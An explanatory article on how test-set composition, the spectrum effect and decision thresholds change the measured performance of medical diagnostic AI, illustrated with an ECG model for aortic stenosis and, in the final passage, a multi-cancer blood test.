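# Test sets that reflect deployment: why realistic patients and rare cases can lower a model's score and make it more useful

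## What a headline score averages over

A diagnostic model is a computer program that uses information about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, a heart tracing or a set of blood values, to estimate whether the patient has a particular condition. To build one, developers give a learning algorithm past cases with known answers, called the training set, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit those answers. They then run the finished model on other cases, called the test set, and count how often it is right. Doctors, hospital buyers and regulators usually see a single figure from this test, called the headline score, such as 93% accuracy.

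A headline score depends on both the model and the test set, so it changes when the patients in the test set change, even if the model stays the same. Test sets that resemble an ordinary clinic, with early disease, rare conditions and blurred photographs, often produce lower scores than sets of clear-cut cases, but the lower score can be more useful to someone deciding whether to use the model. Simple arithmetic explains much of the drop, and a finding about medical tests from the 1970s explains the rest.

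A test set is of little use if its cases have already influenced the model. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, ask for test cases from different patients and different clinical sites than the training cases. Randomly splitting one hospital's records can put different patients in each set and still inflate the score, because both sets share the same equipment and local habits. In *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) add that developers should use a test set only once, on the finished model. They also say that a training set should produce the best possible model, while a test set should give the most realistic estimate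 of how it will do in routine work. A collection that suits one purpose may therefore suit the other badly.

A test set is realistic if it reflects the intended-use population, meaning the people or situations for which clinicians will use the model. For software that reads tissue slides, Homeyer and colleagues define this population as every image that may come up in its intended use, including rare variants of a disease, patients of different ages and ethnic groups, torn or badly stained sections, and images from several makes of scanner. They want developers to write down this definition before collecting test cases. They also admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since nobody can say exactly how blurred a slide must be before it falls outside the intended use.

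### Reading the measures from 1,000 patients

Suppose a model examines 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the person | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Model does not flag the person | 28 | 828 | 856 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The prevalence, meaning the share of people in the set who have the condition, is 10%. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 people whom the model classified correctly, which is 72 + 828 = 900, or 90%. A model that never flagged anybody would also score 90%, because 900 of the people are healthy, so medical papers rarely report accuracy alone. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the model flags, 72 of 100, or 72%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag, 828 of 900, or 92%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are sick, 72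 of 144, or 50%. A doctor seeing a flagged patient wants the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on prevalence.

The software normally produces a graded output, such as a number between 0 and 1, and flags a case when that output is above a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold moves people from the second row of the table to the first, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Researchers who want to compare models without choosing a threshold use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. If each of the 100 sick people is paired with each of the 900 healthy ones, making 90,000 pairs, the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the sick person has the higher output. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Weighing the harm of a false alarm against the good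 of finding a case requires a further measure, net benefit.

### The score as a weighted average

Any test set divides into subgroups: by diagnosis, by severity, by age, by hospital. As long as every case belongs to exactly one subgroup, the following holds without any approximation:

headline score = (share of subgroup 1 × score on subgroup 1) + (share of subgroup 2 × score on subgroup 2) + …

Take a model that is right on 95% of common cases and on 60% of uncommon ones. In a test set where uncommon cases make up 5% of the total, its accuracy is

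(0.95 × 95%) + (0.05 × 60%) = 90.25% + 3% = 93.25%.

Now the developer assembles a new test set in which uncommon cases make up 20%:

(0.80 × 95%) + (0.20 × 60%) = 76% + 12% = 88%.

The model still gives every patient the same answer as before, so the 5.25-point drop is entirely a composition effect, the part of a change in score that comes from a different case mix. With two subgroups, this effect equals the change in share (15 percentage points) times the gap between the two scores (35 points). A wider test set therefore lowers the score if the model does worse on the added cases than on the rest, and raises it if the model does better on them.

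The same calculation shows that a model can do much worse on a small group with little change in its headline score. If the model had been right on only 40% of uncommon cases, its accuracy on the original set would have fallen by only one point, to 92.25%. Homeyer and colleagues warn that larger subsets can dominate a score computed over a whole test set, and they report differences of more than 20% between a model's average performance and its performance on some subsets. Researchers call this problem hidden stratification.

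Real test sets usually differ in more than case mix. A new hospital has different scanners and staff, and the model may do worse there on the same kind of patient. If the model had scored 85% on the developer's new set, the change in case mix would account for 5.25 points of the fall and worse performance within one or both groups for the other 3. Calculating this split requires the subgroup scores.

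A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy in each subgroup, weighted by that subgroup's share of the test set. The same is true of sensitivity if the weights are shares of the sick people, and of specificity if they are shares of the healthy people. It is not true of AUC, which compares pairs of people who may come from different subgroups.

### Representative, heterogeneous and enriched test sets

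People use these words loosely, and each implies something different about the shares in the formula.

A representative test set has the same mix of cases as the intended-use population. If 5% of a clinic's patients have an uncommon condition, about 5% of the test cases should too. The straightforward way to build one is to include every eligible patient who comes in. Petrick and colleagues describe collecting consecutive cases that fit the intended use, over a set period, from academic, community and rural providers. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers start by making sure their validation data sufficiently represent the people doctors will use the device on, MedTech Dive reported.

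A heterogeneous test set contains many kinds of case, but not necessarily in realistic proportions. In a collection pooled from twenty hospitals, for example, the share of uncommon cases can be four times what any of those hospitals would see in a normal year. Such a set can be used to measure performance on each subgroup that is large enough, but its headline score averages over a mix of cases that no real population has.

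Developers usually enrich a test set with uncommon cases to measure the model's score on them more precisely. A representative set of 1,000 patients with 5% uncommon cases has only 50 of them, so if the model's true score on them is 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points. With 500 uncommon cases, it shrinks to about 4. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly notes that in radiology, a set that properly represented rare diseases would have to be very large, often too large to collect. A developer who has enriched a set and knows the true shares in the clinic can weight the score on each group by its true share to recover the score that a representative set would have given.

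The radiology recommendations also mention filling the gaps with synthetic cases. Homeyer and colleagues accept synthetic images for training but not as a replacement for real ones in a test set, because, they argue, every method of making them relies on a simplified model of real variation. That objection seems right for testing, since a simulated slide can vary only in the ways allowed by its designer or the data used to build the generator.

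Enrichment by disease alone, which adds more sick people of the same sort, is a special case. Petrick and colleagues note that it may change only the prevalence, leaving sensitivity, specificity and AUC unchanged, but other measures do change. If the table above had 500 sick and 500 healthy people, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would flag 360 of the sick and 40 of the healthy. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 82%, and positive predictive value would rise from 50% to 90%. *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI* (2026) gives a real example in which prevalence fell instead. The researchers trained a model to find an artery that takes an unusual course near the knee joint, and they enriched their internal data until 37.7% of the scans showed it. In the external test set, which they designed to approximate real-world conditions,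 only 37 of 617 scans (6.0%) did. Precision, another name for positive predictive value, fell the most, while sensitivity and AUC remained high.

### Two senses of "more useful"

A broader test set can lower a model's score and still be more useful if its shares of common and uncommon cases are closer to the clinic's. The score is then a better estimate of how the model will do there. In the worked example, 88% is the better estimate for a clinic where a fifth of the patients are uncommon cases. It is the worse estimate for a clinic where one in twenty are, and the correct figure there is 93.25%.

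A more realistic test set can also lead to a better tool, but only if someone acts on the new estimate. The model that scored 88% is the same one that scored 93.25%, so the new test set alone has not helped any patient. Developers might gather more uncommon cases and retrain the model, or move the decision threshold. A regulator might narrow the intended use. A clinic that can recognise the uncommon cases on arrival might send them straight to a specialist and use the model only for the remaining 80%, on which it is right 95% of the time. Observing the model in use can show that the estimate is better, but showing that the tool is better requires comparing what happened before and after someone acted. A study can easily do one without the other.

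### The spectrum effect

Doctors faced the problem of case mix before anyone sold diagnostic software. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many tests had entered medicine with optimism and then proved worthless. They reviewed a series of investigations and found two main faults. Researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which can make sensitivity and specificity look too high, and had failed to keep the reading of the test independent of the final diagnosis. The tests that disappointed included the carcinoembryonic antigen test, which measures a blood protein that doctors hoped would reveal bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection.

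Later writers called the fault in the range of patients "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect", because a test's accuracy naturally varies between groups of patients even when nobody has made a mistake. They explain that most diseases come in degrees. Diabetes, for example, is defined as starting at a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L, and every measurement carries some error. If the typical error is 0.3, a person whose true value is 7.1 will test below the line more than a third of the time, while a person whose true value is 9 almost never will. Errors are concentrated among people close to the boundary, so the test's measured accuracy depends on how many such people are in the sample.

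Besides measurement error, Usher-Smith and colleagues mention readers who interpret the same scan differently and conditions that resemble the target closely enough to trigger a positive result. B type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, also rises in kidney failure and pulmonary hypertension. Few healthy volunteers have either condition, so a study that uses them as controls will show few of the false positives that will be common on the ward.

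A simulation shows how much sensitivity and specificity can change with prevalence. Each simulated person had a true value, with disease defined as a value of 7 or more, and the test used an imperfect estimate of that value. In one scenario, the true values followed a single bell curve, which was shifted to vary prevalence from about 2% to about 50%. At low prevalence, nearly all the sick people are just above the cut-off, where the test often misses disease, and most healthy people are far below it. Sensitivity is therefore low and specificity high. As prevalence rises, sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Both measures varied by as much as 30%.

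In another scenario, the distribution had two humps, one of clearly healthy people and one of clearly sick people, with few in between. With 20% of people sick in both scenarios, the single bell curve gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, while the two humps gave 98% and 99%. The difference came from how many people were near the boundary. The two-humped shape can arise when researchers recruit patients from a hospital and controls from the community. Similarly, Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a pregnancy test would look better among women at an antenatal clinic and the friends who came with them than in a wider community that includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

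Their hypothetical example follows a family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. A published study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In that sample, where 40% of people were infected, a positive result would have meant a 96% chance of infection. The doctor knows that only about 10% of his own patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, and correcting for this lowers the chance to 78%. That is still too high, because a study in the general population found only 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which lowers the chance to 50%. The table of 1,000 patients shows this case, with 72 true alarms and 72 false ones, where the hospital figures would have led the doctor to expect 97 true and 27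 false. Half the people who get antibiotics because of a positive result do not need them.

The example's specificity of 92% at a prevalence of 10% doesn't quite fit the simulation. On the simulated curve, specificity rises as prevalence falls, so it should be above the 95% found at a prevalence of 20%. At 95% specificity, a patient with a positive result would have about a 62% chance of having the condition. The argument still holds, but the gap is somewhat smaller.

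The spectrum effect arises partly because sensitivity is a weighted average over the kinds of sick people in the test set. A test that catches 95% of advanced disease and 55% of early disease will show a sensitivity of 91% where nine in ten sick patients are advanced and 71% where four in ten are. If only the share of patients near the boundary differed between a hospital and a family practice, one could predict which way accuracy would shift. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compares the accuracy of thirteen tests before and after referral to a specialist, using 156 studies. According to the textbook account, sensitivity should be lower and specificity higher before referral, but none of the thirteen tests fit that pattern. Before referral, seven had higher sensitivity and lower specificity,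 two were better on both measures, and four were worse on both. Sensitivity before referral was 22 points lower for ultrasound for sinusitis and 30 points higher for a fit of coughing as a sign of whooping cough.

Many of these comparisons rest on a handful of small studies. For the seven tests based on signs and symptoms, the confidence intervals overlapped for all but one. Vijfschagt and colleagues also note that pooled analyses of many more tests have linked higher prevalence with higher sensitivity and lower specificity, though with exceptions. Their likely explanations include differences between examiners as well as patients. A family doctor who fears missing a melanoma may use a lower threshold than a dermatologist and call more moles suspicious, and an inexperienced examiner may get less information from an ultrasound. A change of setting can therefore alter both the case mix and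 the way people carry out the test, but the simulation covers only the case mix.

### How large the effect is across many tests

To compare studies that report different pairs of sensitivity and specificity, researchers often use the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. A useless test has a ratio of 1, and the test in the table of 1,000 patients has a ratio of (72/28) ÷ (72/828), or about 30.

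Lijmer and colleagues (1999), in the medical journal *JAMA*, analyzed 184 studies of 218 tests to find which design flaws were associated with higher accuracy. The largest effect came from recruiting sick people and a separate control group. Studies that did this reported diagnostic odds ratios three times as high as studies of the same test in a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) explains that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the healthiest of the healthy. For the test in the table, a factor of three would raise sensitivity from 72% to about 89% with specificity unchanged. The family doctor's hypothetical test has a much larger gap, with an odds ratio about 35 times as high in its hospital study as in the general population. Gaps that large may occur, but the average in Lijmer's data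 is much smaller.

Reviews of individual tests are consistent with the average. The entry *Spectrum bias* in the Catalog of Bias cites a review of 151 studies of an antibody test for rheumatoid arthritis, where studies that recruited cases and controls separately overestimated sensitivity. It also cites a review of tests for carpal tunnel syndrome, where studies that recruited this way overestimated both sensitivity and specificity.

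Diagnostic software has the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) notes that datasets assembled by vendors may contain more disease that is obvious on an X-ray, or more images taken under ideal conditions, than a screening programme would see. But the statistical evidence is more mixed for machine learning than for older tests. In *Empirical assessment of bias in machine learning diagnostic test accuracy studies*, Crowley, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) repeated Lijmer's kind of analysis on 281 results from 114 publications. Studies that recruited cases and controls separately had diagnostic odds ratios 1.27 times as high, but the confidence interval (0.97 to 1.66) includes no effect. Studies that did not report their design had odds ratios 2.11 times as high (1.43 to 3.1).

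Many of the unlabelled studies may plausibly have compared clear cases with healthy controls, which would make the 1.27 an underestimate. Crowley and colleagues' figures are not enough to confirm this, but they show that 28% of the studies did not report their design and 90% did not report the participants' ethnicity. For more than a quarter of these tools, then, a reader could not have found out whether the headline score came from patients as they came in or from two groups chosen because they were easy to tell apart.

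## A heart-valve test from the ECG: adding the intermediate cases

The studies Crowley and colleagues compared differ in many ways besides patient selection, so they show the spectrum effect only indirectly. Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021) at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, measured it more directly in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*. They built the same kind of model twice, once with the full range of patients and once with only the clearest cases.

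Both models test for severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors diagnose it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows how far the valve opens and how fast blood moves through it. A healthy valve opens to an area of at least 2 cm². Tseng and colleagues classed stenosis as severe if the area was below 1 cm², or if the blood's speed, the pressure difference across the valve or a related ratio passed its own limit. Mild and moderate stenosis lie in between, so severe stenosis, like diabetes, is defined by cutoffs on a continuous scale.

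An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It takes ten seconds and is much cheaper than an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Pumping blood through a narrow valve opening strains the heart muscle, and the strain can alter the ECG even though the valve does not appear in it. A model that detects these changes could help doctors decide whom to send for an echocardiogram.

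### The same hospitals, two ranges of patients

Between 1989 and 2019, 480,340 adults at the Mayo Clinic had both tests. Tseng and colleagues kept the 258,607 who had usable valve measurements, had a digital ECG from the 180 days before the scan, and met their other criteria. They randomly assigned half of them to training, 10% to a validation set for choosing the decision threshold, and 40% to the test set. Of the 102,926 people in the test set, 2.5% had severe stenosis, 1.2% moderate, 8.1% mild and the rest none.

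The first neural network, the full-spectrum model, learned to separate severe stenosis from everything else, including mild and moderate stenosis. For the second, the extreme-spectrum model, the researchers removed everyone with mild or moderate stenosis, and everyone with a leaking aortic valve or a leaking or narrowed mitral valve, however slight the fault. It therefore only had to separate people with severe stenosis from people with none of these faults.

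Removing so many people left a smaller set, and the amount of training data can affect a network's performance. To control for this, the researchers repeated the analysis on a random sample of the full-spectrum patients, equal in size to the extreme-spectrum set. The AUC was again 0.87, so the difference in size does not explain the results.

They then tested each model on both ranges of patients, which gave four AUCs.

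| | Tested on the full range | Tested on the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum model | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Extreme-spectrum model | 0.86 | 0.91 |

A study that had recruited only patients at the extremes would have reported a score of 0.91. The same model scored 0.86 on the full range of patients, and the 0.05 drop comes entirely from the change of test patients. Training on the full range raised the score on those patients by only 0.01.

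The full-spectrum model hardly improved on the easier patients. Tseng and colleagues take this asymmetry as evidence that the loss comes from the range of disease and not merely from moving a model to new people. It also suggests that the 0.91 is partly a result of training. The researchers point out that the people at the two extremes differed in age and other illnesses as well as in their valves. The extreme-spectrum model may therefore have learned to recognise an unhealthy heart in general, which is enough when everyone in the comparison group has healthy valves but not when many have a different valve fault.

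At its own decision threshold, the full-spectrum model had 80% sensitivity and 81% specificity. The extreme-spectrum model had 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity on the extremes. On the full range, its sensitivity was almost the same, at 83%, but its specificity fell to 73%.

Mild and moderate stenosis can explain only part of the fall in specificity, because patients with these conditions make up just 9.5% of the people in the test set who do not have severe stenosis. Even if the model had flagged all of them and kept its 84% specificity on the others, the overall figure would have been 76% (0.905 × 84%), not 73%. Other people whom the extreme set left out, such as those with leaking valves, must account for some of the extra false alarms. If, for example, half of the people without severe stenosis had some valve fault, a specificity of 73% would mean that the model correctly cleared 62%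 of them, compared with 84% of the people with healthy valves.

### A decision threshold set on the wrong patients

On the full range of patients, the two models rank people almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.86. But the extreme-spectrum model gives far more false alarms, in large part because of where its decision threshold is set.

Tseng and colleagues chose each threshold to give the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) on the validation set. For the extreme-spectrum model, this set contained no one with an intermediate condition. The resulting threshold cleared 84% of people with healthy valves, but it was too low for a population in which many people have a mildly abnormal heart and a somewhat higher model output.

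Suppose doctors use each model on 1,000 people, 25 of whom have severe stenosis, close to the share in the test set.

| | Severe cases found | Other people sent for a scan | Share of flagged people with severe stenosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum model | 20 | 185 | 9.7% |
| Extreme-spectrum model, as its own test set suggests | 21 | 156 | 11.9% |
| Extreme-spectrum model, on the full range | 21 | 263 | 7.3% |

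A hospital that relied on the extreme-spectrum model's published figures would expect to perform 156 unneeded echocardiograms for every 1,000 people, but would perform 263. Using this model instead of the full-spectrum one would find less than one more severe case per 1,000 people (20.75 against 20 before rounding) and require 78 more scans. Some of these scans would still be useful, since about 12 in every 1,000 people have moderate stenosis, which a doctor may want to know about.

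### Net benefit

Whether an extra 0.75 of a case is worth 78 extra scans depends on how bad it is to miss a case and how bad it is to scan someone unnecessarily. In AUC and the Youden index, that judgement is either missing or implicit. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that makes it explicit.

They start from the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. It is not the same thing as the model's decision threshold. A doctor who would order an echocardiogram for anyone with at least a 5% chance of severe stenosis is willing to scan 20 people to find one case. That doctor treats one missed case as 19 times as bad as one unneeded scan, because 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Net benefit uses these odds as an exchange rate:

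net benefit = true positives − false positives × (threshold probability ÷ (1 − threshold probability))

Both counts are per person tested, or per 1,000 people if that is easier to read. At a threshold probability of 5%, the three rows of the table give:

- full-spectrum model: 20 − 185 ÷ 19 = 10.3 per 1,000
- extreme-spectrum model, as its own test set suggests: 21 − 156 ÷ 19 = 12.8 per 1,000
- extreme-spectrum model, on the full range: 20.75 − 263 ÷ 19 = 6.9 per 1,000

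A net benefit of 10.3 means that using the model is as good as finding 10.3 severe cases in every 1,000 people with no unneeded scans. On the published figures, the extreme-spectrum model looks about a quarter better than the other model, but on realistic patients it is a third worse.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, stress that the reasonable range of threshold probabilities depends on the procedure. They would not expect anyone to require more than a 20% risk before a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, while a threshold of 2% or 3% might suit a skin biopsy. An echocardiogram is painless, and its main drawbacks are expense and waiting time, so a low threshold seems reasonable. But it need not be 5%, and the ranking of the models changes with the threshold. A decision curve shows this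 by plotting net benefit against threshold probability, including the net benefit of acting on everybody and of acting on nobody, which is always zero. The table below gives four points from such a curve, per 1,000 people.

| Threshold probability | Full-spectrum model | Extreme-spectrum model, on the full range | Scan everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 18.5 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| 2% | 16.2 | 15.4 | 5.1 |
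| 5% | 10.3 | 6.9 | −26.3 |
| 8% | 3.9 | −2.1 | −59.8 |

The extreme-spectrum model does better than the other model only at threshold probabilities below about 0.95%, that is, for doctors who would do at least 104 unneeded scans to find one more severe case. Below about 0.6%, scanning everyone is better than using either model. The extreme-spectrum model is therefore the best choice only between about 0.6% and 0.95%, and its advantage there is tiny.

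A model also stops being worth using once the threshold probability exceeds its positive predictive value. A doctor who wants at least a 10% chance of severe stenosis before ordering a scan has no reason to scan people flagged by the full-spectrum model, since only 9.7% of them have it. For the extreme-spectrum model, the limit is 7.3%, although the limit calculated from its published figures is 11.9%. A hospital with a threshold probability of 8% that bought this model would expect a gain of 7.4 per 1,000 but do worse than if it had bought nothing.

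The Youden index also implies a trade-off between missed cases and unneeded scans, though few of its users choose that trade-off deliberately. It weights sensitivity and specificity equally. Among 1,000 people, 25 of whom have severe disease, one percentage point of sensitivity is a quarter of a patient, and one point of specificity is almost ten patients. The index therefore treats one missed case as equal to 39 unneeded scans, which corresponds to a threshold probability of 2.5%. Researchers who maximise it set the threshold probability equal to the prevalence in their validation set, whatever doctors would prefer.

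### How much a new threshold would recover

If the loss comes mainly from a misplaced decision threshold, moving the threshold should recover most of it without retraining. The AUCs allow a rough check. If the model's outputs for people with and without severe stenosis follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.86 implies a sensitivity of 82% at a specificity of 73%, close to the 83% that Tseng and colleagues observed.

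On this assumption, the best decision threshold for a doctor with a 5% threshold probability is much higher than the one they used. It would flag about 15 of the 25 severe cases and 106 other people, and net benefit would rise from 6.9 to about 9.8 per 1,000. The same adjustment would raise the full-spectrum model's net benefit to about 10.4, so the gap between the models would shrink from 3.4 to 0.6. The remaining gap could be somewhat larger, because the bell curves imply 76% sensitivity for the full-spectrum model at its specificity of 81%, but it actually reached 80%.

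At a 5% threshold probability, the better threshold misses ten severe cases instead of four. A doctor who finds that unacceptable has a threshold probability below 5%.

To choose a new threshold, developers need patients from the full range of severity who have echocardiogram results, because the extreme set leaves out the intermediate cases, which are the hardest to classify. They need far fewer patients for this than for training a network.

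### Limits of the experiment

Tseng and colleagues say that the effect may be modest in this example, and that the extreme-spectrum model is still robust enough on the full range for clinicians to use. That is fair judging by AUC. The 69% rise in unneeded scans, from the expected 156 to 263, seems less modest, but these are false alarms from a cheap test, and the number of missed cases barely changed.

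The researchers' full-spectrum set also did not cover the full range of patients. They left out people with pacemakers, artificial valves or earlier heart surgery, because these alter the ECG. More importantly, they excluded people whose measurements disagreed with the doctor's written conclusion. These disagreements are probably most common near the line between moderate and severe stenosis, where one measurement can indicate moderate disease and another severe. The set may therefore lack many of the hardest cases, and a model used in a clinic that sees such patients could score below 0.87.

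Even in the extreme set, the comparison group included some people with weak heart muscle or other structural disease. Tseng and colleagues note that a stricter definition of "healthy" might have widened the gap between the two models. All the patients came from one hospital group and had already had an echocardiogram. The study did not examine whether using either model improved anyone's health.

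### Mild disease in later tests

Two later studies tested models for a wider target, moderate or severe stenosis, and published enough detail to calculate the share of patients each model flagged at each grade of disease, including the intermediate grades. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection*, tested a related Mayo Clinic model on 5,425 patients aged 60 or over at Samsung Medical Center in Korea. Saito, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model Using Phonocardiogram and Single‐Lead ECG*, tested a Japanese model on 951 patients at three hospitals. That model combines eight seconds of heart sounds with a single-lead ECG.

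| Stenosis on the echocardiogram | Korean test of the Mayo Clinic ECG model | Japanese heart-sound and ECG model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 10% |
| Mild | 53% | 53% |
| Moderate | 71% | 91% |
| Severe | 94% | 96% |

The Japanese model does much better than the ECG model at both ends of the severity range, with an AUC of 0.963 against 0.85, and heart sounds account for most of its performance. But both models flagged just over half of the patients with mild stenosis, whom each study classed as healthy. In a letter about the Japanese study, Kothamasu, Sultana and Turaka (2026) suggested that the model may be detecting abnormal valves rather than moderate disease specifically, and asked for a separate specificity for mild cases. The published percentages give a specificity of about 90% for people with no stenosis and 47% for the 43 people with mild stenosis.

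Only 5% of the people counted as healthy in the Japanese study had mild stenosis, so they lowered overall specificity by two points, to 87.9%. In a clinic for older patients where that share was 20%, the same model would have a specificity of about 81%. According to the letter, 167 of the 838 people with "no stenosis" also had none of the three standard echocardiogram measurements recorded, so some of them may have had mild or moderate disease.

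### Moving a threshold to another hospital

Kim and colleagues kept the Mayo Clinic team's decision threshold. AUC was 0.85, as in the original test, but specificity fell from 74% to 65% and sensitivity rose from 78% to 83%. As in the Mayo experiment, the model ranked patients as well as before, and the old threshold flagged a larger share of them. At the original prevalence of 3.7%, the change would mean about 87 more unneeded scans and two more detected cases per 1,000 people.

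Kim and colleagues attribute the lower specificity to other illnesses that produce similar ECG patterns. Their data fit this explanation poorly, since they list high blood pressure for 73% of the patients with moderate or severe stenosis but only 4% of the others. That is implausibly low for a group with an average age of about 75, so the comparison group's records were probably incomplete, and the cause of the lower specificity is still unclear. The researchers also picked four comparison patients for every case, which raised the prevalence to 20%. Their reported positive predictive value of 37% would be about 8% at the original prevalence.

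A threshold can also fail because the outputs are not true probabilities. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's predictions by ten would not change its AUC, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released ECG model that detects several heart conditions. They ran it, without retraining, on 45,878 patients from another hospital. Its average predicted risk of moderate or severe aortic stenosis was 40%, but 5.1% of the patients had the condition. A doctor who applied a 5% threshold directly to these outputs would probably scan nearly everyone.

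Otabor and colleagues then ran the model on its own benchmark test set, where the average prediction was 34% and the prevalence 5.3%, so the inflated risks come from the model, not the new hospital. They largely corrected the problem by adjusting each prediction for the prevalence in the training data, which requires no results from the new patients. With a training prevalence of 5%, the correction multiplies the odds of each prediction by 1/19. An output of 40% becomes about 3.4%, and a threshold probability of 5% corresponds to a raw output of 50%.

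The shift keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot improve how well the model ranks them. The AUC for aortic stenosis was 0.859 on the benchmark and 0.783 at the new hospital, so here, unlike in Korea, a new threshold alone would not restore the original performance.

### People whom no doctor has referred

In nearly all of these tests, the patients had already had an echocardiogram as part of their care, often because a doctor suspected a problem. Isleyen and Bulut (2026), in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, argue that results from such patients should guide use only in people selected in a similar way. Kothamasu and colleagues make the same objection to the Japanese study, because its model is meant to help doctors decide whether to order the scan. They calculate that at a prevalence of 3%, about four in five of its positive results would be false.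 That prevalence is realistic for older adults. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), a review, cites a study in which 3.1% of Americans aged 65 to 85 had moderate or worse stenosis.

Segar, Lambeth and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and longitudinal trajectory analysis of an AI-based ECG model*, tested a model whose developers had trained it on patients with stenosis and a comparison group mostly free of structural heart disease, a design close to the extreme-spectrum model's. The test included 3,632 people from the community who were taking part in a long-running US study. Their average age was 75, and they had no known cardiovascular disease. Only 16, or 0.4%, had moderate or severe stenosis. The AUC was 0.79, and sensitivity and specificity were both 75%. Segar and colleagues chose the decision threshold on these same participants, which tends to overstate performance. Because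 there were so few cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 51% to 90%.

Of the people the model flagged, 1.4% had the disease. At a threshold probability of 5%, net benefit is about −10 per 1,000, so screening this group with the model would be worse than not screening. This is mainly because only four or five people in 1,000 have the disease. At that prevalence, even a model with perfect sensitivity would need a specificity above about 91% to have a positive net benefit.

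However, Segar and colleagues followed the participants for a median of 6.2 years and found that those the model had wrongly flagged were admitted to hospital with moderate or severe stenosis at about four times the rate of those it had correctly cleared, after adjustment for other risk factors. Some of the wrongly flagged people probably had mild disease at the time of the ECG, since the model's median output was 0.52 for normal valves, 0.62 for mild stenosis and 0.74 for moderate or severe stenosis. A doctor might reasonably offer these people a repeat scan after a few years. The net benefit calculated here leaves out any value from that, because it counts every flagged person without moderate or severe stenosis as a false positive. Including it would require evidence that earlier follow-up helps them, and Chen, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled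 electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, class ECG models for valve disease as still mainly at the validation stage.

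## A blood test for many cancers: from known patients to people without symptoms

Researchers have tested most ECG models for valve disease only on patients who were already having heart scans. Galleri, a test from the US company GRAIL, uses a different kind of model to look for signs of many cancers in one blood sample. GRAIL has tested it on people already diagnosed with cancer, on adults with no sign of the disease, and in a randomised trial of 142,250 people in England. Sensitivity was 51.5% among the diagnosed patients and 30.7% in the English trial, while specificity stayed near 99.5%.

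The test relies on fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. DNA carries small chemical tags called methyl groups, and the pattern of tags differs between tissues and changes when cells become cancerous. *Analytical validation of a multi-cancer early detection test with cancer signal origin* (Alexander, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine-learning classifier that analyses the tags at more than 100,000 places in the genome, which together cover over a million sites. The result is positive or negative, and a positive result comes with a prediction of the organ or tissue the signal came from, so that doctors know where to look first. The test can miss a tumour that releases very little DNA. The lowest tumour content that the test detects 95% of the time is roughly 0.1%.

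### Three populations

The Circulating Cell-free Genome Atlas (CCGA) is a case-control study, the design that tended to overstate accuracy in Lijmer's review. In its final stage, Klein, Richards and colleagues ran the test on 2,823 people with diagnosed cancer and 1,254 without (*Clinical validation of a targeted methylation-based multi-cancer early detection test*, 2021).

PATHFINDER 2 recruited adults aged 50 or over at 32 sites in the United States and Canada. None had a suspected cancer, and none had been diagnosed with or treated for cancer in the previous three years. Each took the test once. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of follow-up for 32,007 of them.

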